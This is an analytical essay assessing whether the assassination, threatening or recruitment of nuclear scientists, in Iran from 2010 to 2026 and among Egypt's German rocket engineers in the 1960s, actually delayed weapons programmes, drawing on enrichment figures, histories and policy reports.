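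Dagan preferred assassination partly because he feared the alternative, a large attack on Iran. By about 2011 Netanyahu and his defence minister, Ehud Barak, had concluded that covert action could no longer delay Iran enough and that only bombing would. Dagan argued that killing a few important people would make a large attack unnecessary. Israel launched that attack in June 2025. It explained the timing by saying that Iran's weapons work had "accelerated significantly" in recent months, according to FDD's *The 9 Iranian Nuclear Scientists Israel Has Eliminated* (2025). If that was true, the earlier killings had at most delayed the work. They may have delayed it by years, which Dagan would have counted as a success.

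Michael Hayden, who directed the CIA from 2006 to early 2009, also thought the killings worked, telling Bergman that in his broad judgment they had a great impact on the programme. He had read secret reports on Iran that few people have seen. But he left the agency before the first of the five assassinations, and a judgment this general doesn't show which work, if any, stopped.

A killing can slow a weapons programme in four ways. It can remove a skill that nobody can learn from documents, remove a manager, frighten other scientists, or force the state to spend time and money on security. These effects depend on different conditions, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

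### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain from experience and that documents do not fully convey. An engineer who has fired hundreds of explosive charges may recognise a bad one without being able to write down how. Killing him delays a project that needs this skill if few colleagues share it and he had not yet taught it to anyone.

The best-known argument that nuclear weapons depend on such skill is *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi. They interviewed designers at the American weapons laboratories, who had spent years learning from older designers and comparing their own predictions with the results of nuclear tests. Computer programs could not replace this judgment, because they only approximate an explosion and a designer has to know how far to trust them. MacKenzie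 and Spinardi also noted that Britain did not test a bomb until 1952, although British scientists had worked at Los Alamos during the war, and that the Soviet Union still needed four years after 1945 despite having a spy's description of the American design. They concluded that if design and testing stopped for long enough, and the last experienced designers died without training successors, nuclear weapons would in a limited sense be "uninvented", because a government could still build them but would have to work out much of the craft again.

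An American experiment from the 1960s suggests otherwise. The weapons laboratory at Livermore asked a few young physicists, who had new doctorates but no weapons experience and no access to secrets, to design a nuclear bomb. In about three years they produced a design that the laboratory's experts thought would probably work. They didn't have to build it, though, and many of the difficulties that MacKenzie and Spinardi describe arise during construction. But MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviewees designed compact and highly reliable weapons, while a state that wants a single crude device can accept a heavier and less reliable one. Tobey argues that crude weapons are now more a matter of engineering than of science, and that the technicians who operate the machinery may be the hardest people to replace. Sanctions lists and military announcements are unlikely to name these technicians.

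Mark Fitzpatrick, a former American diplomat who specialised in non-proliferation, doubted after the June 2025 strikes that Iran had lost the knowledge. An Associated Press report carried by Arab News, *Israel killed at least 14 scientists in an unprecedented attack*, quotes him as saying that the blueprints would survive and that "the next generation of Ph.D. students will be able to figure it out". He accepted that the killings would set the work back for a time but expected Iran to rebuild. His argument is stronger for physics and calculation, which universities teach, than for practical work with explosives that has been done at only a few secret sites.

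The tacit-knowledge argument is both weaker and stronger for Iran than for the United States. Iran has never tested a nuclear weapon, so none of its scientists had the experience that the American designers valued most. Some did have practical experience with components, such as firing explosives inside steel chambers at Parchin and filming the results. Most of the known work of this kind took place before the Amad Plan closed in 2003 or 2004. Anyone who learned it during the plan was at least in his forties by 2025, and if the organised project really ended with the plan, nobody younger had replaced these men in the same role. Killing them would therefore remove much of the experience Iran had.

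The scientists worried about losing the project's knowledge. At the 2003 meetings, Tehranchi wanted future work to begin with a record of everything the project had done. Ali-Mohammadi also wanted the records gathered, but he added that the project must keep its good staff, so he evidently did not think the records were enough. Israel took much of the archive in 2018, and the Institute for Science and International Security says that in June 2025 Israel also destroyed a copy in the basement of the project's headquarters in Tehran. Nobody outside Iran knows whether other copies exist.

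University teaching also preserved some of the knowledge. Tehranchi supervised dozens of master's and doctoral theses. Abbasi-Davani published with colleagues at several universities on neutrons from deuterium reactions, a subject the Institute connects to his work on the neutron initiator. The Institute believes that he and his former Amad colleagues used the universities to create a pool of recruits for secret work. If so, the men had been training their replacements for 20 years, which weakens the Institute's conclusion that their deaths did lasting damage.

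### What the 11 men knew

The Institute argues that the killings of June 2025 deprived Iran's weapons programme of its most capable and experienced people. It counted how many of the 11 men on the Israeli military's list had each kind of expertise.

| Expertise | Men with it, of 11 |
|---|---|
| Explosives, or setting them off at many points at once | 6 |
| Neutron initiators | 4 |
| Diagnostics for tests of weapon components | 4 |
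| Computer codes or simulation relevant to weapons | At least 3 |
| Ballistic missiles | 3 |
| Buying equipment abroad | 2 |
| Theory of gas centrifuges | 2 |
| Nuclear propulsion for submarines | 2 |

The counts add up to at least 26, so the men had more than two of these skills each on average. People who understand both the explosives and the neutron physics are especially valuable, because in a bomb the two have to work together within a tiny fraction of a second. Most of the skills in the table belong to weaponisation, and only two of the men had worked on the theory of centrifuges. The men were 60 on average and had more experience than anyone likely to succeed them, but several were close to retirement, so Iran would have had to replace those men soon anyway.

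The table does not show how many people with the same skills are still alive. Jordan and Whitlark suggest that thousands more scientists may be working inside Iran, but that figure is too broad to help, because most nuclear scientists have never handled a neutron initiator. The State Department's estimate that SPND employed up to 1,500 people is also too broad, because it includes administrators and people who work on other weapons. The number for each skill could be three or 30, and the effect of the killings depends mostly on that number.

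### Why the number of survivors matters

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a secret project has 20 specialists: eight in explosives, six in computation, four in diagnostics and two in neutron initiators. It needs at least one person in each field. A survivor can train a replacement in two years, but if a field has nobody left, newcomers need six years to rebuild it from documents.

A single killing cannot remove all the project's experts in any of these fields. It delays the project by a few months while a colleague takes over. If the killings are more than two years apart, the project replaces each victim before the next killing, so it could lose five people in a decade and still have experts in every field.

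If attackers kill 11 of the 20 at random in one night, the chance that both initiator specialists die is 11/20 × 10/19, or about 29%, compared with about 5% if they kill five. If both die, the project is delayed by six years, even though nine of its specialists are still alive. So 11 deaths at once can do far more than 11 times the damage of one.

The damage also depends on who dies. An attacker who knew the project well could cause the same six-year delay by killing only the two initiator specialists, while one who chose badly could kill 16 people and still leave a specialist in every field. Because the fields can recover at the same time, the slowest one determines the delay. If the initiator work needs six years, losing all the diagnostics specialists as well does not lengthen the delay.

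Of the attacks before 2025, those of 29 November 2010 came closest to eliminating Iran's specialists in one field. Shahriari and Abbasi-Davani were both neutron specialists, but Abbasi-Davani survived and lived another 15 years. The other assassinations killed men in different specialities, months or years apart, and even on Bergman's count nine of Mossad's 15 targets survived. The Institute itself calls the earlier killings disruptive in the short term but manageable for Iran in the long term. It expects Iran to have much more difficulty recovering from the 2025 killings, because Israel killed so many people at once, bombed their workplaces and threatened anyone who might replace them.

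The example assumes that the attacker can identify the critical people, which Tobey thinks is very difficult. A government needs to know who has solved the problems so far and who will be needed next, and the answer changes as a project moves from physics to engineering. He cites Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in wartime Germany. Robert Oppenheimer, the scientific head of the American bomb project, called Heisenberg's position in German physics essentially unique. In December 1944 American intelligence sent Moe Berg to a lecture of Heisenberg's in Zurich with a pistol and permission to kill him if he gave any sign that a German bomb was close. Heisenberg gave none, and Berg left him alone. The German project was not close to a bomb, so Heisenberg's death would have delayed nothing. The Allied scientists had overestimated his part in it, even though several of them had studied with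 him.

Israel had better information than Berg did. It had the archive, and the precision of its strikes suggests that it also had informants. But the archive shows who mattered in 2003, and most of the people on Israel's list mattered then. It is harder to establish whether the same men were essential in 2025, particularly for university teachers whose recent role is described only by unnamed officials who spoke to FDD.

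### Managers

A manager's death can do more harm than a specialist's if powerful officials trusted only him, or if he alone knew how the parts of a project fitted together. Secrecy makes the latter more likely, because each group learns as little as possible about the others' work. The Institute found that at least six of the 11 had been senior managers at SPND, and it argues that only a few people probably understood the most recent work as a whole.

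An old memo offers some support. It records a committee's discussion of a method Abbasi-Davani proposed in 2000 for choosing an underground nuclear test site. According to the memo, his colleagues thought he had taken on too much and needed a project manager to take over part of the job. A project with plenty of capable managers would have been less likely to overload one man. But Iran then had two decades to train more managers before he died.

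Fakhrizadeh's death should be the best test, since he had led the weapons effort and its successors for about 20 years. Middle East Forum's *Is It True That Iran's Nuclear Knowledge Can't Be Bombed Away?* treats it as obvious that losing him set the programme back, and recommends removing more scientists. But the Washington Post reported at the time that his death would have little effect on the nuclear programme Iran was then running. Both could be partly right. In 2020 that programme was mainly enrichment, which the civilian nuclear authority ran, while Fakhrizadeh was responsible for the ability to build a bomb. SPND survived him, and the United States was still sanctioning new managers and groups there in 2025, though that does not mean it worked as well without him.

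Tobey doubts that any one manager is essential. He thinks that if General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had died during the war, the US Army would very likely have found another hard-driving manager. In a 2014 article, Jordan argued that terrorist groups often survive the killing of their leaders, partly because bureaucratic organisations have rules for replacing them. A defence ministry is far more bureaucratic, but the comparison does not settle the matter, because a new head of a laboratory also needs to understand the research.

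The 2026 killings went further into SPND's leadership than those of 2025. Israel killed the organisation's chairman and a former chairman on one day, and its head of research a month later. Iran has had to replace people at several levels of SPND within a year, which is a much harder test than Fakhrizadeh's death.

### Fear

Fear could slow a programme if it made scientists leave or good students avoid the subject. In principle, even isolated killings could have these effects. But the programme would slow only if people were free to leave and the state could not find others willing to take the risk.

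There is good evidence that Iranian academics were afraid. After Ali-Mohammadi's death in January 2010, Reza Mansouri, a cosmologist in Tehran, told Physics World (*Fear grips Iranian academics*) that he and his colleagues were living in "an atmosphere of fear". That November, the day after the attacks on Shahriari and Abbasi-Davani, *Fear rises among Iranian physicists* (Dacey, 2010) described a similar mood. During the Twelve-Day War, dozens of students at the University of Sistan and Baluchestan, nearly 1,000 miles from Tehran, protested to demand better protection and the cancellation of exams, according to Times Higher Education's *Israel’s strikes have sent shockwaves through Iran’s academic community*. Fear had evidently spread far beyond the weapons programme, but that doesn't show that it made fewer people willing to work on a bomb.

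Evidence of scientists leaving comes mainly from Mossad. Its former head, Yossi Cohen, said in his 2021 interview that some had abandoned their work after Israeli warnings, as Ynetnews' *Marble bases and bombs* reports. He may well be right, though he has an obvious interest in other scientists believing it. An opinion article in Physics World in November 2025 predicted that younger researchers might abandon sensitive fields to avoid the danger. The prediction is reasonable, but the author was arguing against the killings and had no figures on what students had done.

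The people closest to the early victims mostly stayed. Abbasi-Davani recovered from his wounds to lead Iran's nuclear authority, and three of Shahriari's co-authors were still at his university 15 years after his murder. Fouladvand remained head of research at SPND after an attack that killed his wife. These cases show that a core of experienced people carried on, but they are not a fair sample, because they come from a list of the dead, which would omit anyone who quietly moved to another field.

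The Iranian state also has some control over recruitment. Responsible Statecraft's *Iran's nuclear advances went on, even as its scientists were picked off* says that the government reserves a significant share of university science and engineering places for children of families it considers loyal. The Revolutionary Guards pay for many students at Imam Hossein University. Some of these students may be ambitious or committed enough to accept the danger, and the authorities can offer them jobs that private employers cannot match. Killings could help recruitment by making martyrs of the dead. But loyal students are not necessarily the most able, so fear might lower the quality of recruits without reducing their number.

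### The cost of security

Protecting scientists takes money and guards, but losing contact with colleagues probably harms their research more. Scientists who cannot meet freely, travel or use ordinary telephones find it harder to solve problems together. Hunting for informants makes this worse, because honest colleagues come under suspicion too.

Iran has certainly borne some of these burdens. Fakhrizadeh was already travelling with a convoy of guards in 2020. After June 2025 Iran moved surviving scientists into hiding, according to a Telegraph report summarised in Ynetnews' *‘Dead men walking’*. The search for informants must also have become more urgent. In *How Mossad’s ‘Foreign Legion’ Breached Iran’s Nuclear Program* (Taqi, 2025), Tom Warrick of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, said the way Israel operated inside Iran showed that Mossad had penetrated the country's security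 services. Nobody has estimated how much working time Iran has lost to all this.

Security also makes the programme harder to watch. Tobey warned that there will be fewer leaks when secrecy becomes a matter of life and death, and that foreign governments need information about a programme to direct export controls, diplomacy and military action. Israel's success in 2025 suggests he overestimated Iran's ability to keep secrets, but his warning may apply better to the period since, because the surviving scientists now have much stronger reasons to hide.

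Tighter secrecy can in turn make a later killing more damaging. If fear of spies leads managers to tell fewer people how the work fits together, each of those people becomes harder to replace. In this way, attacks that did little damage in 2010 or 2012 may have made Iran more vulnerable in 2025, though no public evidence confirms this.

### Enrichment from 2009 to 2025

Because outsiders cannot measure weaponisation, critics of the killings usually cite enrichment, which IAEA inspectors have measured for years. Responsible Statecraft, a magazine that opposes American military intervention abroad, compared the agency's figures with the dates of the killings. Iran had produced almost no enriched uranium by November 2006, shortly before Hosseinpour died. The table combines the magazine's figures for 2009 and 2015 with rounded figures from IAEA reports in the years between. All are running totals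 of the uranium Iran had enriched to up to 5%, given as the weight of uranium hexafluoride gas, which is about two thirds uranium.

| IAEA report | Total produced (kg) | Average yearly increase since the previous row (kg) | Assassinations since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2009 | 1,763 | | |
| November 2010 | About 3,200 | About 1,400 | Ali-Mohammadi |
| November 2011 | About 4,900 | About 1,700 | Shahriari, Rezaeinejad |
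| November 2012 | About 7,600 | About 2,700 | Ahmadi Roshan |
| May 2015 | About 16,000 | About 3,300 | None |

Iran's enrichment output grew faster in each period, including those when assassins killed four scientists. Iran had 3,936 centrifuges running in November 2009 and had installed more than 19,000 by May 2015. It had also begun enriching some uranium to nearly 20%. Responsible Statecraft concludes that the killings of 2010 to 2012 did little or nothing to slow Iran's progress.

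The 2015 agreement then shrank the programme, which the killings had not done. Iran sent 97% of its low-enriched uranium to Russia and put more than 13,000 centrifuges into storage. Its stock began to grow again after the United States left the agreement in 2018. When Fakhrizadeh died in November 2020, the IAEA, which now counted only the uranium itself, put the stock at about 2,400 kilograms. By mid-2025 it was more than 9,000 kilograms, including the 440 or so enriched to 60%. Part of that growth followed from his death, because parliament reacted within days by passing a law that ordered more enrichment.

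Still, these figures are weak evidence about the effect of the killings. Most of the men killed worked on weaponisation, so their deaths could have crippled bomb design without reducing centrifuge output. Ahmadi Roshan was the exception. Output rose faster in the year he died than in the year before, but he was one employee of a large enrichment plant, and the machines were already in place.

Enrichment totals also hide damage. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz, but production still rose in 2010, the year the attack became public. If the loss of 1,000 centrifuges barely shows in the totals, the loss of a physicist would not show. During the same years, sanctions made parts harder to buy, and the interim agreement of 2013 limited what Iran could enrich. Without knowing how fast Iran would have expanded otherwise,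 one cannot separate the effects of the killings, Stuxnet, sanctions and the agreement.

Analysts at the time faced the same difficulty. In *Are Iran Assassinations Working?*, published in The Diplomat in January 2012, days after Ahmadi Roshan's death, Dina Esfandiary of the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London judged that assassinations, sabotage and sanctions had together slowed Iran and given diplomats more time, perhaps only a few months. But they had not changed Iran's decision to continue, and she saw no clear plan for using the extra time. Diplomats used the next three years to reach an agreement, though sanctions had probably done more than the killings to bring Iran to the talks.

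A direct measure of the killings' effect would be the time Iran needs to turn its enriched uranium into a working bomb. American intelligence agencies and the IAEA believed that Iran had abandoned its organised weapons effort in 2003. If they were right, there was no such effort for the killings from 2010 to 2020 to delay. The killings could only have lengthened the time Iran would need if its leaders ever ordered a weapon, and the only sure way to measure that time would be for Iran to try to build one.

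### The wider record since 1944

The largest comparison of such attacks, by Jordan and Whitlark, covers nearly 100 cases. They found that at least four countries, the United States, Israel, Britain and the Soviet Union, targeted scientists working on nine national nuclear programmes. Since 1950, scientists working for Egypt, Iraq and Iran have been targeted most often.

Jordan and Whitlark conclude that killing experts may delay a programme but is unlikely to end it. It may even make a government want nuclear weapons more, because the public treats the dead as martyrs and rallies behind the state. Iraq is an example. An unknown killer beat Yahia El-Meshad, who led the Iraqi nuclear programme, to death in a Paris hotel in June 1980. That year Mossad also allegedly bombed the home and firm of an Italian engineer, Mario Fiorelli, as a warning to Europeans who were helping Iraq. Israel still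 thought it necessary to bomb Iraq's reactor in June 1981, and Iraq then continued its nuclear work in secret.

So far, other researchers have only this summary of the study. Jordan's curriculum vitae of February 2026 still lists the full version, "Targeting the Talent", as work in progress, although she presented it at academic conferences in 2022, 2023 and 2025. Without the list of cases, nobody else can check how the two authors decided whether a programme had slowed, or how they separated the effect of an attack from the effects of war, sanctions or lack of money.

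States attack scientists in the programmes that frighten them most, and those are often the most determined ones. Such programmes might well have lasted longer than others even without the attacks, so their survival does not prove that the attacks had no effect. The collection also groups very different acts, from the capture of German physicists at the end of the Second World War to threats and murder. In nearly every case the attackers targeted individuals, so the record is a better guide to the assassinations of 2010 to 2020 than to the air strikes of 2025.

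### What is known since June 2025

Early official assessments of the damage were more modest than the claims of the governments that had ordered the strikes. Trump said the attacks had obliterated the nuclear programme. Davenport (2025), in *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program*, reported that early intelligence assessments and the head of the IAEA suggested a delay of perhaps only months. But those estimates concerned the nuclear facilities, so, like the enrichment figures, they are weak evidence of how the scientists' deaths affected weaponisation.

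Iranian officials gave mixed accounts of their losses. One said that hundreds of nuclear scientists could replace the dead. The president of Shahid Beheshti University, which lost five, acknowledged that the deaths had left a gap that would take time to repair, but said the university could fill the men's places. Tasnim, a news agency close to the Revolutionary Guards, published both statements. The Institute quotes the president in support of its view that the losses of 2025 will be hard to make good, although he also said the men could be replaced.

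According to Ynetnews, Israeli experts told the Telegraph that a new generation had already taken over the dead scientists' roles, and called the replacements "dead men walking". Ronen Solomon, an Israeli intelligence analyst, said that some of the remaining scientists were adapting missiles to carry nuclear warheads. These accounts don't establish how capable the replacements are, and the sources had reason to present the danger as continuing. An inexperienced successor could take years to learn to do the same work.

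Outsiders have struggled to confirm even who died. Frontline's reporters, investigating the strikes with The Washington Post, could at one stage confirm the names of only about five of the scientists. Outsiders therefore have little chance of learning who has replaced them.

The 2026 war killed more scientists and did much more damage to the sites where they worked. In an April 2026 news story carried by WHMI, a Michigan radio station, the researcher Jim Lamson said that he and his colleagues had identified at least 11 weaponisation sites attacked since 2024, including SPND's headquarters, its explosives testing sites and several research universities. He expected the attacks to create extra obstacles in the near term, but said that their full effect on Iran's ability to build a weapon "remains unclear" and that Iran's intentions were even harder to assess. Other experts in the story thought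 that Iran could replace the people more easily than their expertise.

The same story described a danger missing from all the arguments about delay. If the Iranian state weakened, scientists might sell their knowledge abroad, or officials might lose control of uranium at undisclosed sites. Kelsey Davenport, who works on non-proliferation policy at the Arms Control Association in Washington, thought in April that the risk of nuclear material reaching the black market was still low.

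## Threats, offers and travel limits: coercion short of killing

Besides killing scientists to stop them from working on weapons, governments have threatened them and their families, kidnapped them, and offered them money or better jobs elsewhere. A scientist's own government may also pressure him to keep working and avoid foreign recruiters. Egypt in the early 1960s is the best case for comparing these methods, because the same group of engineers faced nearly all of them from Israel or West Germany.

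### The campaign against Egypt's German engineers

After the 1956 Suez war, Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, decided that rockets could give him a military balance with Israel, but Egypt did not have the engineers to build them. In 1958 companies working for Egypt began advertising in German and Austrian newspapers, and they recruited up to 600 specialists, according to *Agenten, Wissenschaftler und „Todesstrahlen“* (Riegler, 2014), a study based on Austrian, German and Swiss archives. Most of them built jet aircraft. The rocket factory employed at most 20 Germans, many of them from a research institute in Stuttgart, and some had worked on the V-2 missile during the Second World War.

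Egypt tested its rockets in July 1962 and paraded them through Cairo. A few weeks later Mossad obtained a letter in which Wolfgang Pilz, who led the Germans' technical work on the rockets, ordered parts for 900 of them. Isser Harel, who then ran Mossad, had learned that the guidance systems barely worked. He reasoned that Egypt could not mass-produce the rockets until the Germans fixed this, so he planned to kidnap or kill the Germans. The Jerusalem Post's *An atmosphere of near panic*, an extract from Bergman's history of Israeli assassinations, describes how Mossad agents kidnapped Heinz Krug in September 1962 and took him to Israel. Krug's Munich company bought equipment for the rocket factory. He told his interrogators how the project was organised and offered to go home and spy for them. Harel feared that he would go to the German police instead, and had him shot.

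Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Damocles* gives a conflicting account, in which Otto Skorzeny, a former SS officer recruited by Mossad, killed Krug near Munich. Mossad is responsible in both accounts. In November 1962, parcel bombs sent to Pilz's office maimed his secretary and killed five Egyptian workers. In February 1963, Hans Kleinwächter, an electronics expert, survived an ambush. The attacks killed none of the leading rocket engineers.

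The threats ended in a public scandal. In early 1963 two men working for Mossad, an Israeli and an Austrian, told the daughter of Paul Goercke, one of the senior engineers, that her father must leave Egypt. Swiss police arrested the men, and a court convicted and expelled them. David Ben-Gurion, Israel's prime minister, needed to avoid a quarrel with West Germany, which was paying reparations and secretly supplying arms. *Stopping the Development of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Oren, 2022) adds that German contacts were also helping to finance Israel's nuclear reactor at Dimona. Harel strained relations further by leaking anti-German stories to the press. Ben-Gurion forced him out in March 1963, and the violent part of the campaign effectively ended.

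Oren's article is about an internal Mossad history of the affair, which the agency wrote in 1982 and has since released with many passages blacked out. The history shows that the campaign also displaced other intelligence work, though this was less visible. Harel sent many surveillance teams across Western Europe and supervised them himself, and the recruitment of spies in Egypt, Syria and Jordan became a lower priority. Stolen mail and documents came to 30,000 pages within a few weeks, and the analysts who had to read them could not do anything else.

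### What brought the engineers home

West Germany's first attempt to get its engineers back came before Israel attacked anyone. In 1961 the transport minister, whose ministry subsidised the Stuttgart institute, demanded that it dismiss everyone involved in the Egyptian project. Eugen Sänger, the institute's founder and the best-known of the group, gave up his work in Cairo. His colleagues, who had lost their posts in Stuttgart, moved to Egypt for good because it was now their best employer.

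On 26 March 1963, with the Swiss arrests in the news, officials met in the chancellor's office in Bonn. Hans Globke, the senior official there, thought the constitution made a law against such work abroad unlikely, and suggested finding the scientists other jobs. Riegler shows that the foreign ministry also opposed a law because it feared for West Germany's relations with the Arab states, which might respond by recognising East Germany. Officials expected Nasser to replace the West Germans with engineers from the Soviet bloc. Israel regarded the legal objections as an excuse for delay, and was partly right, since the diplomatic objections mattered too.

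The evidence that job offers worked comes mostly from news agency reports and is mixed. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Germany Reportedly Luring Scientists from Egypt with Higher Pay* relayed unconfirmed reports that two of about ten rocket scientists had left. Another 120 people, 60% of the staff at an aircraft fuselage factory, had given notice for the end of the year, evidently 1964. But early in 1965 the agency's *Number of German Rocket Experts Reported Increasing in Egypt* reported more than 120 arrivals since December, which more than made up for the departures. Egypt could evidently still hire skilled Germans two years after the bombs.

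Egypt had more trouble replacing the missile programme's leaders. Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Egypt Loses All Major German Missile Experts; Seeks to Replace Them* reports that Pilz refused to renew his contract and left Cairo in secret, and that his lawyer confirmed no German still held a senior post in the programme. The agency's *German Scientists Reported Leaving Cairo; Worked on Rockets* describes at least 80 departures from the rocket and jet programmes in five months. It attributes them to Egypt's shortage of hard currency to pay salaries, financial inducements from the German government and industry, and low morale after Bonn decided to open diplomatic relations with Israel. It does not list fear of Mossad as a reason, though engineers might have been reluctant to admit to that.

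Historians disagree about which kind of pressure deserves the credit. Owen Sirrs, an American defence intelligence analyst who wrote a history of the Egyptian programme, credits both Bonn's repatriation of the scientists and Israel's coercion, according to Middle East Quarterly's review of his book, *Nasser and the Missile Age in the Middle East* (2007). Bergman, as Jewish Virtual Library quotes him, says that nearly all the scientists accepted the jobs Germany offered, perhaps because they feared for their lives. The journalists Dan Raviv and Yossi Melman consider the intimidation largely successful, in an account excerpted in Mosaic's *The Nazi Who Became a Mossad Agent* (2016). The most sceptical account is Mossad's own internal history, which says that the campaign may not have been worth the effort and that the whole affair might have been exaggerated.

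The timing suggests that job offers did more than violence to make the engineers leave. The attacks stopped in the spring of 1963, but most recorded departures came at the end of 1964 or in 1965, when contracts were running out and Egypt was short of money. Ferdinand Brandner, the Austrian who led the jet engine team, wrote in his memoirs that Egypt had already lost interest in rapid progress by early 1964. Fear may have made the engineers more willing to accept an offer, but most did not leave out of fear alone. It is also unclear how much of a threat the programme posed. New Lines Magazine's *The Nazi Fugitives Hired by Israel* describes the rockets as many years from being able to threaten Israeli cities, and Nasser scrapped the programme after they performed badly in the 1967 war.

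Both methods had an unusually good chance of working in Egypt, because the programme depended on a few foreigners, who could go home to a prosperous country whose government would help them find work. Iran's weapons specialists are Iranians, and their government wants them to stay.

### Heisenberg and Iraq's suppliers

The American operation against Werner Heisenberg, which ended when Moe Berg decided not to shoot him in Zurich, began as a plan to kidnap him. In the autumn of 1942, the émigré physicists Victor Weisskopf and Hans Bethe proposed seizing him during a visit to Switzerland. Officials ignored the idea for more than a year. Then the Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped to the Allies with a sketch Heisenberg had given him, and persuaded General Groves that it showed a bomb. It most likely showed a reactor, and Oppenheimer had assured Groves that it did not show a workable weapon.

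By February 1944 American intelligence officers were planning to fly Heisenberg out of Switzerland, parachute with him into the Mediterranean and meet a submarine. The officers would kill him if the Germans were about to catch them. Tobey takes the danger of the plan as a sign that Heisenberg's survival was not a priority. The officers dropped the plan because they could not find him, and when he next travelled to Switzerland they sent Berg instead. Berg entirely gave up the idea of killing him after a dinner that week, at which Heisenberg spoke of Germany's coming defeat. Bethe said in 1993 that the kidnapping might have made sense when he suggested it, but not by 1944, when the Allies knew little was happening in Germany.

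Kidnapping is therefore milder than killing in name only. It takes more people and time than a shooting, so the kidnappers are more likely to be caught, and a captive who goes home can describe them. The Americans were prepared to kill Heisenberg because kidnappers were more likely to be caught, and Harel had Krug killed so that he could not describe his captors.

The 1980 bombing of Mario Fiorelli's home and firm, allegedly by Mossad, was a warning to Iraq's other European suppliers. The firm, which Jordan and Whitlark identify as SNIA Techint, was supplying Iraq with laboratories for handling radioactive material. Like Egypt's engineers, the suppliers' staff were foreigners who could stop work without betraying their country. But they worked for firms whose governments had approved the contracts, so frightening one engineer would not cancel a sale.

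### The warnings of June 2025

During the Twelve-Day War, Israel threatened Iranian scientists on a much larger scale. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, it used social media to warn far more people than the scientists it killed that they would die if they worked on nuclear weapons. It also offered rewards and safety to people anywhere in Iran who passed on information about secret nuclear work. The Institute believes Israel wanted to discourage recruits and prevent the programme from recovering. Anyone who joined a secret project would have to assume he was risking his life, and perhaps his family's, and that a colleague might be an informant.

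These threats were much more credible than those Harel's men had made in 1963, because Israel was killing scientists as it issued them. They also reached people whom Israel could not identify, and so could not threaten by letter or by visiting a relative, including students who had not yet chosen a field.

But a threat works only if people believe that obeying will keep them safe, and Israel gave experienced scientists little reason to think so. It had justified killing the first nine by the knowledge they had built up over decades. A man who left the Amad Plan in 2003 and has taught ever since still has that knowledge, and he cannot easily prove to a foreign intelligence service that he has stopped using it. Only unnamed officials had accused some of the university teachers, whose colleagues may well have concluded that academic work offered no protection. The threat makes more sense to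 a 25-year-old, who can still choose a different career.

No public figures show how many Iranians have refused weapons work or come forward as informants since then. The best evidence would be in Israeli and Iranian files, which both governments have reasons to keep secret.

### Defectors and science centres

The United States has instead tried to get scientists to leave Iran. Around 2005 the CIA began a programme to persuade Iranian officials and nuclear specialists to defect. American officials told reporters in late 2007 that fewer than six well-placed people had defected, and that none could describe the whole nuclear programme. The journalist Daniel Golden later reported that the agency had secretly paid for academic conferences abroad, which gave Iranian scientists a reason to travel and its officers a chance to approach them.

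Shahram Amiri, a researcher at Malek Ashtar University, which is linked to Iran's defence ministry, disappeared during a pilgrimage to Saudi Arabia in 2009. In June 2010 he appeared in contradictory videos, saying in one that American and Saudi agents had kidnapped him and in another that he was studying freely in the United States. The next month he went to the office in Washington that handles Iran's affairs and asked to go home. American officials said that he had come willingly and that the CIA had agreed to pay him about $5 million for information. They suspected that Iran had put pressure on his family, who had stayed behind. Iran welcomed him as a hero, then imprisoned him, and hanged him for spying in 2016.

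His defection probably gave the CIA useful information but is unlikely to have encouraged others to defect. A scientist who leaves alone exposes his relatives to punishment, and one who tries to take his whole family is likely to attract attention before they go. Sanctions also undermine American offers. Once Washington has publicly listed a scientist as a weapons expert, he finds it harder to travel or take a job abroad and has little prospect of getting off the list.

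Western governments had more success with Soviet weapons scientists, whom they paid to stay in their own countries. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, thousands of specialists in nuclear, chemical and biological weapons lost most of their income, and the United States, the EU and Japan feared that some would sell their skills to other states. In 1992 they agreed with Russia to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which began work in 1994. A similar centre opened in Ukraine. The centres gave grants for civilian research, often paid directly to the scientists. The Moscow centre supported more than 50,000 people.

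Western grants may have made Russian scientists less willing to work in countries such as Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea. The best evidence is a survey of 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists, published in 2005 by Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber. About 20% said they would consider working in such countries, and scientists who had received Western grants were significantly less likely to say so. But the survey measured only what scientists told an interviewer, and those who won grants may have had better prospects anyway.

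American auditors were less impressed by a related US Energy Department programme, which was meant to keep weapons experts at home. In December 2007 the Government Accountability Office reported that, of about 6,450 scientists paid through the 97 projects it examined, more than half had never claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction. Officials at several Russian and Ukrainian institutes also told the auditors that the grants helped them to recruit younger scientists.

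The centres did not reach everyone either. Vyacheslav Danilenko, the former Soviet weapons expert linked to the explosives work at Parchin, went to Iran while the centres were operating. He has said he worked only on industrial diamonds there. The centres also needed the consent of the scientists' own government. Russia gave it while it was poor but announced in 2010 that it would leave, and the Moscow centre later moved to Kazakhstan. Iran has never agreed to anything similar, so Western governments could offer its scientists money only in secret.

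### Pressure from a scientist's own government

A government that fears for its scientists usually guards them, and guards can also stop them from leaving. Egypt tightened security around its rocket programme after the first attacks and gave pistols to the Germans working on it, according to The Critic's *Egypt's secret Nazi brains trust*. The Germans could still leave when their contracts ended. Iranian scientists have less choice. Those the authorities have moved into hiding, as they did with survivors of the June 2025 strikes, cannot easily meet a foreign recruiter, resign or change fields, whether or not they wanted the protection.

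Iran has also punished a scientist for staying out of its programmes, if Omid Kokabee's account is true. He was a doctoral student in laser physics at the University of Texas when Iranian authorities arrested him in early 2011, during a visit home. A court sentenced him to ten years in prison for cooperating with a hostile government. In a letter from prison, he said he was jailed for refusing to work on military research. The authorities released him in 2016, after surgeons removed a cancerous kidney. Nobody outside the Iranian government can confirm the motive, but a student who knew of the case would have had reason to worry about refusing.

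China now restricts the movement of some of its AI specialists, as it has long restricted its nuclear scientists. In March 2025 the authorities reportedly advised AI executives not to visit the United States, for fear of data leaks, technology theft and attempts to hire them away, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission before leaving*. The advice was not a ban, but in May 2026 Bloomberg reported that founders, researchers and executives the government considered strategically important now needed official approval before any trip abroad.

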